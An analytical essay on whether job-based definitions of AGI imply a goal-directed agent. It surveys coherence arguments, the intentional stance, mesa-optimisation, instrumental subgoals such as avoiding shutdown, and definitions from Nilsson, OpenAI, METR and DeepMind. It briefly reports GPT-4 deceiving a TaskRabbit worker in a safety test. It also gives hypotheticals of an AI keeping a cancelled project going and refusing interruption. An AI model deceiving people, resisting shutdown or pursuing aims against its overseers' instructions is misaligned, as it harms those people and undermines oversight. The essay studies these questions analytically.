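# Whether AGI defined as doing all economically valuable jobs must be a goal-directed agent

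## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers and companies set the exact threshold differently, and some count a system as AGI once it can do all, or most, of the jobs that people do for pay. OpenAI's charter contains a well-known definition of this type. A goal-directed system chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about, and an agent is a system that acts on the world in pursuit of a goal. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous concern goal-directed agents in particular, since a very capable system pursuing an outcome nobody wanted would be hard to stop. It therefore matters whether AI that can do everybody's job has to be such an agent.

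The question is difficult because a job-based definition describes a system's output, such as a translated contract, a repaired boiler or quarterly accounts, while goal-directedness describes how the system chooses what to do. Two payroll programs can print identical payslips even if one follows a fixed table and the other compares plans for getting everyone paid on time. An employer couldn't tell which program was which by inspecting the payslips. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes what a system's makers (or evolution) selected it to do well from what the system itself aims at. Insects sustain complicated societies without any insect aiming to do so. A program could trade shares very profitably without understanding how its trades affect anyone.

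A job is a lasting role that includes deciding which tasks need doing, whereas a task, such as producing a payslip, is one bounded piece of work with a checkable result. Whoever makes that decision every week for years, while circumstances change, at least appears to be pursuing a goal, so the answer to the question is not obviously "no".

### Three readings of "imply"

The strongest claim would be that job-based AGI is goal-directed *by definition*, in the way that a bachelor is unmarried. A critic could refute this just by describing, without contradiction, a system that does all the jobs and pursues no goal, even if nobody knows how to build it. One example is a lookup table that stores a suitable response for every possible situation, though it would be too large to fit in the physical universe.

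A weaker claim is that AGI is goal-directed *by necessity*, meaning that any system people could actually build that could do all the jobs would have goals. A single workable design without goals would refute this claim, but the lookup table does not, because people could not actually build it.

Another claim is that AGI will be goal-directed *in practice*, because of what people are likely to build and pay for. One workable design that isn't goal-directed would be only weak evidence against this claim, since it may be slower or more expensive than the alternatives and find no buyers. Ngo argues for something like this on economic grounds, saying that the broader the task, the more an owner gains from a system that can find its own way to the result, including ways nobody trained it to use.

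Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from switching between these meanings. Grace (2021) makes this complaint about a dispute over utility theory in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace argues that one side focused on logical implication, when forecasting depends on whether a consideration changes the probabilities. The complaint is fair, but it would also be a mistake to treat a tendency as proof that the alternatives are impossible. Those alternatives matter a good deal to people who hope to design a safer system.

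### Goals as the maximisation of expected utility

The most formal account of having a goal comes from decision theory. A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given the action. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles obey a few axioms, some utility function exists for which the agent behaves in exactly this way. One of the axioms is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

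The standard defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can lose money. Suppose someone will pay a cent to swap an apple for a cherry, a cent to swap a cherry for a banana, and a cent to swap a banana for an apple. A trader can offer these swaps in turn and leave this person with the original apple and three cents less. Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments. They seem to show that a very intelligent system, which would not leave itself open to such losses, must maximise expected utility and must therefore be pursuing a goal.

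Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the last step fails because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot on a track takes two steps, and at each one it can go left, go right or stay put. That gives nine possible histories. Its wiring always makes it go left and then right, for no reason. Now define a utility function that gives 1 to the history "left, right" and 0 to the other eight. The robot always gets the highest possible score, so it maximises that utility function perfectly. If the wiring produced a different history, such as "stay, left", we could define a utility function that gives 1 to that history instead.

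Even when chance affects what happens, a robot that reacts to what it observes can be described as maximizing expected utility. Let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the action its wiring produces after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The robot then scores 1 at every step, whatever it observes, so its expected total over two steps is 2, the maximum. The same is true of a robot that only twitches or a bottle cap that stays still. But because the function is derived from the behaviour afterwards, it doesn't help predict what the robot will do next, which is the main reason to attribute a goal to it.

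The utility account is therefore too weak, because it counts every system as goal-directed. Nobody would employ the twitching robot, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about AGI. A job-based definition already excludes nearly all such useless behaviour. The remaining question is whether a system without goals can produce the useful behaviour that jobs require.

Another decent reply to Shah is that coherence arguments regain their force for agents whose preferences concern outcomes. In the track example, we can assume that utility depends only on the robot's final position and remaining charge, and that more charge is better, other things equal. Going left and then right leaves the robot at the middle with 8 units, while staying put twice leaves it there with 10. Every utility function of this type ranks the second result higher, so none makes "left, right" the best plan. Both conditions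 are needed. Without the one about charge, a utility function could assign 1 to "at the middle with 8 units" and 0 to every other ending, which would make "left, right" optimal again.

Grace extends the reply by arguing that whether a sequence of actions is coherent depends on the preferences that produced it. A traveller who buys a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home ends up where they began, but has lost nothing if they wanted a visit. Her main example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant prefers agreeing to offers, its choices are coherent. If it prefers cheap, good memberships but weighs price against quality differently from one comparison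 to the next, it is wasting money by its own standard, and there is pressure to fix this. That pressure can come from the assistant itself, its makers, or competition with assistants that waste less.

She guesses that such repairs usually make a system more goal-directed in the everyday sense, because a system that stops working against itself moves the world further in some direction. But she cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. The argument also does not obviously apply to a system that has nothing resembling preferences to begin with. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, even if growing coherence tends to come with more of it.

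All of this supports the claim about what will happen in practice but does little to support the stronger claims. The argument also still needs the premise that the system's preferences are about outcomes. Developers may well make that premise true by rewarding the system for results during training. But then the argument depends on how people train AI, and the theorem supplies only the later steps.

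### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, started from prediction instead of choice. His example is an opponent trying to predict a chess computer's next move. The opponent could take the physical stance and trace the electricity through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. He could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. Or he could take the intentional stance, which means supposing that the machine has certain information and goals, working out the most rational move given both, and expecting that move. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so only the intentional stance was of practical use to an opponent.

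On Dennett's account, someone who calls the computer goal-directed is recommending a way to predict it. He did not claim that the machine really has beliefs and desires, and he thought doubts about whether it does were misplaced, because the calculation comes out the same whatever we call the states we ascribe to it. A thing is an intentional system only relative to someone trying to explain or predict it, and the same person can take one stance to play against the machine and another to repair it.

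An obvious worry is that this definition includes too much. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, any object qualifies if assuming that it will behave rationally is a useful way to predict it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett gives the example of a thermostat that closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. This explanation fits the thermostat's behaviour but adds nothing, because the mechanical explanation is just as short. Bennett therefore proposes a condition of unity, under which talk of goals is justified when it connects behaviour that a mechanical account would leave unconnected. For example, an animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and a purely physiological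 description would not show anything those episodes have in common.

The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* uses much the same idea to repair the utility account. On its definition, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising something. For the twitching robot, that program prints "twitch" over and over; a program that modelled the whole world and then searched for the utility-maximising twitch would be longer and no more accurate. For a strong chess program, the shortest predictor models it as trying to win. Shah replied under the post that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptop is trying to achieve something, yet they have no reason to fear their laptops. That objection applies to the version of the idea that depends on who is doing the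 predicting. It seems to me weaker against the shortest-program version, which doesn't depend on what the user knows.

 

Ngo objects instead that the stance works only for someone who already knows roughly what the goals are. We know the goals in chess, such as checkmate, winning material and keeping the king safe, but we aren't given the goals of a neural network with a trillion parameters. The stance makes the question about jobs almost too easy to answer. The quickest way to predict a system that did everything a good bookkeeper does would be to suppose that it wants the books to balance, so job-based AGI would be an intentional system more or less automatically. (Nate Soares makes the related claim that carrying out long tasks is itself a form of wanting.) But an employer couldn't infer from this classification alone what the system would do if the books stopped mattering.

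### Search inside the system

A third group of researchers looked at how systems work internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and co-authors, 2019) distinguishes a system that training has optimised *for* something from a system that itself optimises. The learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that score well. The resulting network usually need not be one. For example, the algorithm selects an image classifier for low error, but the classifier does not search for anything when it labels a photograph.

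However, the search could sometimes produce a network that runs its own search. The paper calls the learning algorithm the "base optimizer" and such a network a "mesa-optimizer". A system counts as an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The network's objective may differ from the learning algorithm's, which is why the paper treats mesa-optimisation as a safety problem.

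This account avoids the failings of the other two. It excludes the twitching robot, whatever utility function someone writes for it, and the laptop, even if its owner can't explain what it does. Ngo calls it a promising start but raises two problems. First, nobody can say with confidence what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything, and it would be odd for a definition of goal-directedness to leave humans in doubt. Second, the definition groups very different things together. A person planning a career meets it, but so do gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce error, and a chess engine, whose objective concerns only the game.

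On this view, nobody could tell from a job description whether job-based AGI has goals. They would have to examine how the system works internally, because one system might use search to do a job that another does without it.

### Ngo's six traits

Ngo's own proposal gives up on a single test. He treats goal-directedness as a bundle of abilities, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
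- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, long ones included.
- Consequentialism: it decides between plans by the value of the outcomes they produce.
- Scale: its choice responds to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

He offers the list as a starting point and does not claim that it is complete. He thinks that a calculator probably has none of the traits, and that a satellite navigator has a limited consequentialism and perhaps a little of the rest. Filling in the details, and adding a human manager for comparison, gives something like this:

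| Trait | Calculator | Route navigator | Human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | Next to none: its map shows the car, not the effect of its own advice | Full: knows that staff react to what she does |
| Planning | None | Compares many routes, and only routes | Compares hiring, training, delaying, giving up |
| Consequentialism | None | Limited: picks the route with the earliest arrival | Strong, within the law, her promises and office custom |
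| Scale | None | One trip | Months or years, across a whole department |
| Coherence | Nothing to unify | High, since it has one criterion | Partial: wants growth and also a quiet life |
| Flexibility | None | Reroutes around a traffic jam | Can change the plan or question the aim |

The navigator column is instructive because the navigator plans by outcomes but considers only what is on its map, so it will never suggest a telephone call in place of the journey. The manager also falls well short of the maximum, since she keeps promises that have become inconvenient and her aims conflict. A system could therefore do her job as well as she does without being a perfect maximiser of anything, and arguments that assume perfection assume more than the job requires.

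Ngo expects AI systems to have some of these traits without others. A system trained only on abstract descriptions of events could model the world in great detail without including itself. Another could make long plans but consider only restricted types of plan, because its training never rewarded anything else.

### Three senses of "goal-directed"

The traits come in degrees, so answering "is it goal-directed?" with a plain yes or no will mislead. Three senses of "goal-directed" cover most of what people mean by the question.

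*Task-level goal pursuit* is working towards an assigned result within one bounded task, then stopping. It requires some planning, sensitivity to outcomes and enough flexibility to get round an obstacle. A program that tries to fix a fault in some code, runs the tests and tries another fix if they fail does this to a greater degree than the navigator.

*Long-term goal pursuit* means steering towards an outcome over weeks or years, through obstacles that nobody listed in advance. It also requires high scale and coherence, because a system that keeps forgetting its aim or replacing it with another will not get a factory built. The manager pursues goals this way, as does anyone who raises a child or sees a lawsuit through.

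*Goals of its own* are outcomes that a system goes on pursuing when the people in charge change their instructions. None of the six traits measures this. Suppose a company tells an AI system to organise a conference in Lisbon, then cancels the event after the system has spent four months on venues, speakers and visas. If the system cancels the bookings and asks what to do next, it was pursuing the company's goal, but if it quietly keeps negotiating with the hotel, holding the conference has become a goal of its own.

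A system can have goals of its own over a short horizon. For example, it might refuse to be interrupted for the last ten minutes of a task. The Lisbon system pursued a long-term goal for four months, regardless of how it reacted to the cancellation. The difference between having goals of one's own and pursuing long-term goals matters for the jobs question. Even if some job requires years of steering toward an aim, it doesn't follow that the worker must keep pursuing that aim against the employer's wishes, which most employers would regard as a defect.

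### Instrumental subgoals

People usually worry about goals because very different goals can require the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain aims would help with almost any final goal in almost any situation: staying in operation, gaining resources, improving one's technology, and improving oneself. Earning and saving money is a familiar example, since it helps whether one wants a boat or a cure for malaria. Such aims are called instrumental subgoals, and in an AI system they would include avoiding shutdown.

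How far the thesis applies depends on what "goal-directed" means. Ngo notes that the final goal must be large enough in scale to benefit from extra resources, and that the system must identify ways to get them and pursue those ways even where they lead to extreme results. Acquiring land would not help a navigator reach the airport sooner, but more money and less interference are useful nearly every day to a system charged with keeping a company profitable for twenty years. The content of the goal also matters, since a very capable planner whose goal was to remain under human direction would have little reason to resist that direction.

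Shah has used navigation software to argue that planning by itself does not produce these subgoals. The objection is that a navigator uses a map someone else made, while a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and any good model will include the fact that money and computing power are useful. That is true, but knowing that resources are useful is different from acting to get them. A financial adviser may know exactly how a client could get rich without wanting the client's money. It is much less clear whether a system that must also act on its knowledge, all day and without supervision, could know that resources are useful and not try to get them.

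### Autonomy is a separate matter

Autonomy means working without a human directing each step, regardless of whose goal the work serves. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list autonomy and goal-directedness as separate items among seven dimensions of agency, along with representation, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, and learning. Their example of a driverless taxi shows why the separation is useful. The passenger names the destination, and the car handles everything else, including split-second manoeuvres that leave no time to consult a human. The car is highly autonomous even though it doesn't choose where to go. Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most goals of current AI systems, while the systems are free to form subgoals and carry out plans.

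A system can also be goal-directed with little autonomy. For example, a planning system that has to get a signature before every action may still be pursuing a ten-year aim. So a definition of AGI that includes the word "autonomous" adds a requirement about supervision, and showing that such a system must also have goals takes a further argument.

### Where the system ends

Every verdict so far has assumed agreement on what counts as "the system". A language model alone receives text and produces text. A scaffold is ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its outputs and calls it again. The model and scaffold together may run a project for a week, so they may pass a test for long-term goal pursuit that the model alone fails.

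Whether a system is goal-directed can also depend on whether the people working with it are counted as part of it. Shah describes a person who decides each morning what an AI system should do, while the system plans no further than that evening. Together they pursue goals for years. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, recounts a real case, a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. The model got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had set the overall aim and suggested using TaskRabbit. The model on its own improvised an excuse, but if the researchers are counted as part of the system, the system had a plan with a purpose.

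Groups of people raise the same issue. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent itself. Nothing guarantees that the group's goals match its members', and Ngo adds that members who learned to cooperate could form a goal-directed whole even if none of them is much of an agent. So anyone who offers a counterexample, in which all the jobs are done without an agent, has to say whether "without an agent" applies to each part or to the whole arrangement, and whether the arrangement includes the people giving the orders.

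### The view that general intelligence already includes agency

Some definitions of AGI would answer the question by themselves. Calderonio reviewed five from the research literature and found that they treat general intelligence as an ability shown through agency. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took intelligence to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2022, Andrea Roli and colleagues required a truly general AI to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. Roli's definition therefore makes AGI goal-directed in a strong sense. Legg and Hutter's requires less, since a goal assigned by someone else would satisfy it. Neither defines AGI by the jobs it can do, so a definition by jobs appears to be a different test.

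Calderonio disputes the consensus he describes. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a human presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement and finish the car. He denies that the robots decided anything, because they executed a program that already allowed for adaptation, whereas a living organism can receive an input and decline to act on it. This is a reasonable argument against saying the robots have goals of their own. But improvising a part in order to finish a car is a good example of task-level goal pursuit. Needing a human to start the work doesn't rule that out, since many human projects also begin when a manager orders them.

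Chai and Railton defend a different kind of link, calling agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because acting and then comparing the result with what one expected is a powerful way to learn. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got better as its developers removed human input. If this holds for the whole range of paid work, it supports the claim that AGI must be an agent. But their own list of systems that take no actions, and so do not usually count as agents, includes AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, a job that used to occupy skilled people for long periods. AlphaFold is narrow, but Ngo suspects that a broad system could also be highly capable without being an agent. He can imagine language models improving until they answer questions no human can answer, without acquiring any of his six traits,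 because he thinks training has to select for those traits and intelligence alone does not bring them. He acknowledges, against his own view, that humans became generally intelligent by having to get things done in an open-ended world, and that this may turn out to be the easiest way to train a machine as well.

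## The employment test and the OpenAI Charter: what the definitions say about autonomy

Legg and Hutter built the pursuit of goals into their definition of intelligence. People who define AGI by work have mostly described a level of output, and either left agency out or mentioned it in a word or two. How much of the question remains open therefore depends on which definition one starts from.

An early definition of artificial general intelligence already concerned work, both industrial and military. Mark Gubrud gave it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about how new technologies might upset the balance between military powers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, quotes the definition in its briefing *AGI*. The definition covers AI that at least matches the human brain's complexity and speed and can learn general facts and draw conclusions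 from them. Such AI must also be "usable in essentially any phase" of industrial or military work that would otherwise require a person's intelligence.

Later job-based definitions dropped the comparison with the brain and kept the part about usefulness. "Usable" suggests a user, and in Gubrud's scenarios the users are governments, which decide to arm and use AI to automate weapons production. His definition does not give the systems goals of their own. But "essentially any phase" covers planning a campaign and keeping an army supplied through a winter, and officers do those things by working towards an outcome for months. If that work can't be done any other way, Gubrud's AGI pursues long-term goals that belong to the general staff.

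### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with what he called the employment test. To pass, AI programs must have at least the potential to completely automate economically important jobs (quoted in *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Nilsson measured progress by the "fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024).

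Nilsson's employment test measures only performance and sets no condition on how a machine chooses what to do. The word "completely" comes closest to requiring autonomy, since a job isn't completely automated if a person still has to direct the machine. Nilsson also argued only that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. A test also needs the converse, that a machine able to do those jobs has human-level intelligence, and this inference is most likely to fail for a system that works in an unfamiliar way.

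The test's difficulty depends on which jobs are on the list. In a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson showed 22 sample jobs from a database of more than 1,500. They range from dishwasher, hand packer and roofer's helper to paralegal, marriage counsellor and lodging manager, but do not include chief executive. The sample does include meeting and convention planner, the job the AI system in the Lisbon example was doing before the company cancelled the event. A machine could fail at the five jobs that most clearly need months of steering and still score 17 out of 22, or 77 per cent.

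Nilsson wrote that programs must be able to do people's jobs, whether or not employers have actually automated them. Part of his reason was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Slow adoption is another reason not to require actual automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity.

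This choice affects what we can learn about agency from the test, because a system can have a capability that nobody uses. Suppose a hotel's AI system could run the hotel for a year, but the owner makes it ask for instructions every morning. It passes as a lodging manager because it has the ability, even though nobody ever sees it pursue a goal beyond the end of the day.

MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a standard list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This would make scoring much easier, but an exam is a short task with questions chosen by someone else and a clear end point. A trainee can pass every exam in hotel management and still manage a hotel so badly that it fails within months. A machine that passed all the exams would demonstrate task-level goal pursuit at most, and a similar limit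 applies to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

Nilsson wanted researchers to build one general-purpose, educable system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, and he opposed building a special-purpose system for each. In his lecture, he quotes Alan Turing making a similar argument for the universal computer, that one machine can be programmed to do all the jobs that would otherwise need an endless supply of different machines. A teachable system would also cope better with the buggy-whip problem, because when one job vanishes and another appears, people could retrain the system instead of designing a new one.

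None of this is part of the test, though. Two hundred programs that each did a few jobs would score the same as one program that had learned them all. And being able to learn any job doesn't require being able to choose which job to learn.

MIRI saw part of this difficulty. In its explainer, MIRI describes a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs. It says this wouldn't be a general intelligence, because it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another or solve arbitrary problems. The underlying idea is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is about achieving goals. Yet MIRI leans towards the employment test as its working definition. The Kludge AI it describes would fail that test because it is terrible at most tasks, but a kludge that could do every job would pass even if it couldn't transfer any learning. The test therefore leaves out the goals that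 are part of MIRI's concept of AGI.

### The Charter, word by word

OpenAI's Charter, published thirteen years after Nilsson's proposal, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the terms in this definition bear on whether AGI must be a goal-directed agent.

The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" adds an explicit condition that Nilsson's test lacks. A program that did any paid work better than a person but waited for a typed request before each small step would not be AGI under the Charter. OpenAI stipulated autonomy as part of the definition, so we can't conclude from the Charter that the work itself requires autonomy.

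Autonomy is also different from having goals, as the driverless taxi example showed. OpenAI didn't specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. It might have to run without instructions for an hour or for a year, and only the year-long requirement would make it likely to pursue long-term goals.

The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems", which leaves it unclear whether each system must do most of the work or whether all of them together must. "Ships that carry most of the world's grain", for example, describes what the ships do together. If the systems are also counted together, the definition could fit thousands of narrow programs, which is roughly what Eric Drexler's AI services would be. OpenAI's later explanation of its corporate structure refers to "a highly autonomous system", which excludes a collection of narrow programs unless the collection counts as one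 system.

The Charter's requirement that systems "outperform" humans is a higher standard than matching them. Gubrud's systems needed only to rival the brain, and Nilsson's machines had to do a job acceptably. Sarma and colleagues report that a common wording in expert surveys is "at least as well as a typical human". The difference matters for a system that copies people. A perfect copy of an average bookkeeper keeps books only as well as average bookkeepers do, although it can work around the clock and a firm can run a thousand copies.

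OpenAI didn't specify whether speed and price count as performance. If they don't, a system trained to copy human workers has to find better methods than theirs to outperform them, and searching for better ways to reach a result is much of what Ngo means by planning and consequentialism. But some work doesn't require that search. Pocket calculators, for example, outperformed every clerk at arithmetic and probably had none of the traits Ngo describes.

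"Most" allows exceptions. If some work really does require steering towards an outcome for years, a definition that includes "all" covers that work, while a definition that includes "most" may leave it out. How much it can leave out depends on the unit, and the Charter counts work where Nilsson counted jobs. Take a small hotel with five staff, with jobs from Nilsson's list and invented figures:

| Job | Hours a week | Hours spent steering months ahead | Pay per hour |
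|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 40 | 0 | $15 |
| Housekeeper | 40 | 1 | $15 |
| Receptionist | 40 | 2 | $18 |
| Convention planner | 40 | 12 | $30 |
| Lodging manager | 40 | 20 | $45 |

If AI does everything except the steering, it covers 165 of the 200 hours, or 82.5 per cent. Measured by pay, it does $3,609 of the $4,920 in weekly wages, or 73 per cent. Either way, that is most of the economically valuable work. But it can do only the dishwasher's job completely, so it scores one in five on Nilsson's measure.

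A system could therefore reach the Charter's threshold for *work* without pursuing any long-term goal, as long as people kept doing the steering. This calculation assumes that steering takes up separate hours from other work, which is open to doubt, since a good manager's plans for the summer also affect how she handles a complaint in March. It is also debatable whether a system that waits for the planner's decisions is "highly autonomous". If the definition required "all" economically valuable work instead of "most", the AI would have to do the steering too, and the argument would depend on whether steering needs a goal-directed system or only seems to.

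METR's definition requires expert-level automation of "the vast majority" of non-physical work, including "complex, months-long projects". Without that second phrase, the definition could have left out long projects. The phrase points to long-term goal pursuit more directly than the word "autonomous" does, because it describes the work that has to get done.

The term "economically valuable" also excludes some work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this measure assumes other work is less valuable. Parents, for example, guide a child for eighteen years without a wage. A definition based on paid work thus leaves out some of the longest-term work people do, for reasons unrelated to what machines can do.

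### What replacing a worker presupposes

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asked whether an independent judge could apply the leading definitions of AGI to an actual system. He or she scored each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, including explicitness about autonomy. This criterion penalises only silence or vagueness, so a definition that openly accepts work done on request can score as well as one that requires self-direction. The economic definitions, represented by OpenAI's Charter, score "partial" because, Aguilera Briones argues, the idea of replacing a worker implies a position on autonomy that the definition doesn't state.

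A law firm example shows what that position might be. Suppose a system drafts excellent motions whenever someone asks for one. If the firm needs a person to notice deadlines and decide what to ask for, that person is doing part of the paralegal's job. The replacement is complete when the lawyer can ask the system for work as seldom and as vaguely as she used to ask the paralegal. So a full replacement needs about as little direction as the worker did. The amount of direction varies greatly between jobs. A roofer supervises a helper all day, while a lodging manager may hear from the owner once a quarter.

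This argument is more useful than the Charter's opening words because it infers autonomy from the jobs themselves instead of stipulating it. A system that replaces a lodging manager must work for a quarter without instructions, which looks a lot like pursuing a long-term goal. The argument doesn't show that the system must have goals of its own, and most employers would consider such goals a defect.

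The "partial" score is a little odd, because the Charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous" and Aguilera Briones's reason for the score doesn't mention those words. The criticism that autonomy is left unstated fits Nilsson's test better than OpenAI's definition. The score can still be defended, because the criterion concerns autonomous goal-setting, and "highly autonomous" could describe a system that sets its own goals or one that only works unsupervised towards goals it receives. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that one author did all the scoring and that independent raters have yet to test it, so a single score is weak evidence.

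Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If a job were just the sum of its tasks, one might expect the two dates to be close, so the gap may be weak evidence that experts think a job involves more than its tasks. Deciding which tasks to do could account for some of the 69 years. Sarma and colleagues also mention that full automation requires deployment and that people give very different answers when a question is framed differently. A gap this large between such similar questions probably reflects unsettled opinions more than any shared theory of jobs.

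### Definitions that keep autonomy separate

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate autonomy from the definition of AGI. They rate systems by the breadth of their abilities and by their performance, which runs from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. A separate scale describes the role a system plays in use: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. These roles range from a tool that helps with small tasks under a person's control to an agent that works without direction. Better performance makes the more independent roles possible but doesn't require them, so a Superhuman system is still Superhuman if people only consult it when they choose to.

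Under the Google DeepMind team's scheme, AGI doesn't imply agency, if "agency" means working without supervision. The scheme leaves open whether AGI must have goals, because the team deliberately defined AGI by what a system can do and left out its internal processes. An AI that only advises people, as a consultant does, could still have hidden goals of its own. The team also rejects economic value as the only measure of which tasks matter, so its definition isn't strictly job-based.

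The economist Pascual Restrepo's definition requires even less. In his growth model for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), AGI is a technology for turning computing power into work. If an hour's worth of bookkeeping takes *q* units of computation and each unit costs *p* dollars, doing it by machine costs *qp* dollars, and a human bookkeeper can't expect to earn much more than that for long. With *q* = 50 and *p* = $0.10, the limit is $5 an hour.

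A manager's work also has a *q*, presumably a larger one. But the model has no term for what happens inside the computer, so a search through plans and a table of stored responses count as the same technology if they use the same amount of computation for the same work. That is reasonable in a theory of wages and growth. It also lets an economist assume that machines will do all valuable work without taking a position on agency, so the model isn't evidence for either side.

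Sarma and colleagues distinguish most explicitly between autonomy and economic definitions of AGI. Their survey of AGI forecasting lists eight definitions, with "autonomous goal-pursuit" separate from the economic ones. This definition covers systems that independently formulate and pursue complex goals in many fields without a human specifying the methods. Sarma and colleagues write that a system might be AGI on an economic definition while lacking this ability. Such a system would be a counterexample to the claim that AGI defined in economic terms must be a goal-directed agent.

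However, the paper doesn't describe such a system. Language models also did most of the drafting, with researchers directing, checking and revising the text. The remark is better read as a summary of how the field uses its terms than as a result. The paper's restatement of OpenAI's definition omits "highly autonomous" and replaces "outperform" with "at or above human level", which makes the separation look clearer than the Charter's wording allows. Its description of goal pursuit also doesn't distinguish forming goals, which comes closer to having goals of one's own, from choosing methods, which a driverless taxi does whenever it picks a route.

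### When automated work stops being valuable

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist, objects that what counts as "economically valuable" changes. Once machines can do a piece of work cheaply, nobody pays much for it, so it stops being economically valuable. A system that took over most valuable work would therefore eliminate the economic value that its status as AGI depended on.

The hotel example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the price of everything the AI does there falls by 95 per cent. Its $3,609 of weekly work now sells for about $180, while the steering still costs $1,311. The AI's share of the valuable work falls from 73 per cent to 12 per cent, although it is no worse at that work. If it met the Charter's definition before the price fell, it no longer does.

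Steering remains valuable in this hotel because the example assumes that the machine can't steer. Under that assumption, a definition that followed current prices would end up testing for long-term goal pursuit after all. If the machine could instead plan brilliantly but had no hands, planning would become cheap and the hotel would still have to pay its dishwasher. The work that stays valuable tends to be work that machines do badly or for which customers insist on a person. A marriage counsellor might keep her clients because they want to talk to somebody who has been married. Work that needs agency would be the main thing left only if agency were the last ability machines acquired, which is a prediction about technology that doesn't follow from the definition.

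One solution is to use the list of jobs that exist at a particular date. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold from forecasting and risk work: the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers adopt it. Later prices then don't affect the test, and a job stays on the list even if it becomes obsolete. But a list from 2025 omits the jobs people will invent for directing the machines, and those jobs may include much of the long-term steering.

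### The definition in use

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The Charter leaves the specifics to later agreements. It doesn't list occupations, set an exam or name an outside judge, so anyone applying its definition of AGI would have to decide how much autonomy counts as "highly autonomous".

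OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made the definition of AGI more pressing, because it excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. METR cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the two companies had defined AGI financially, with a threshold of $100 billion in profits. That definition did not require agency. A company might earn the money from a system that only answers questions while its engineers, lawyers and sales staff do all the planning.

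Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, also sets a financial target, but the system itself has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Although the sum is tiny by comparison, the test is far more informative about whether a system pursues long-term goals, provided that nobody else makes the business decisions.

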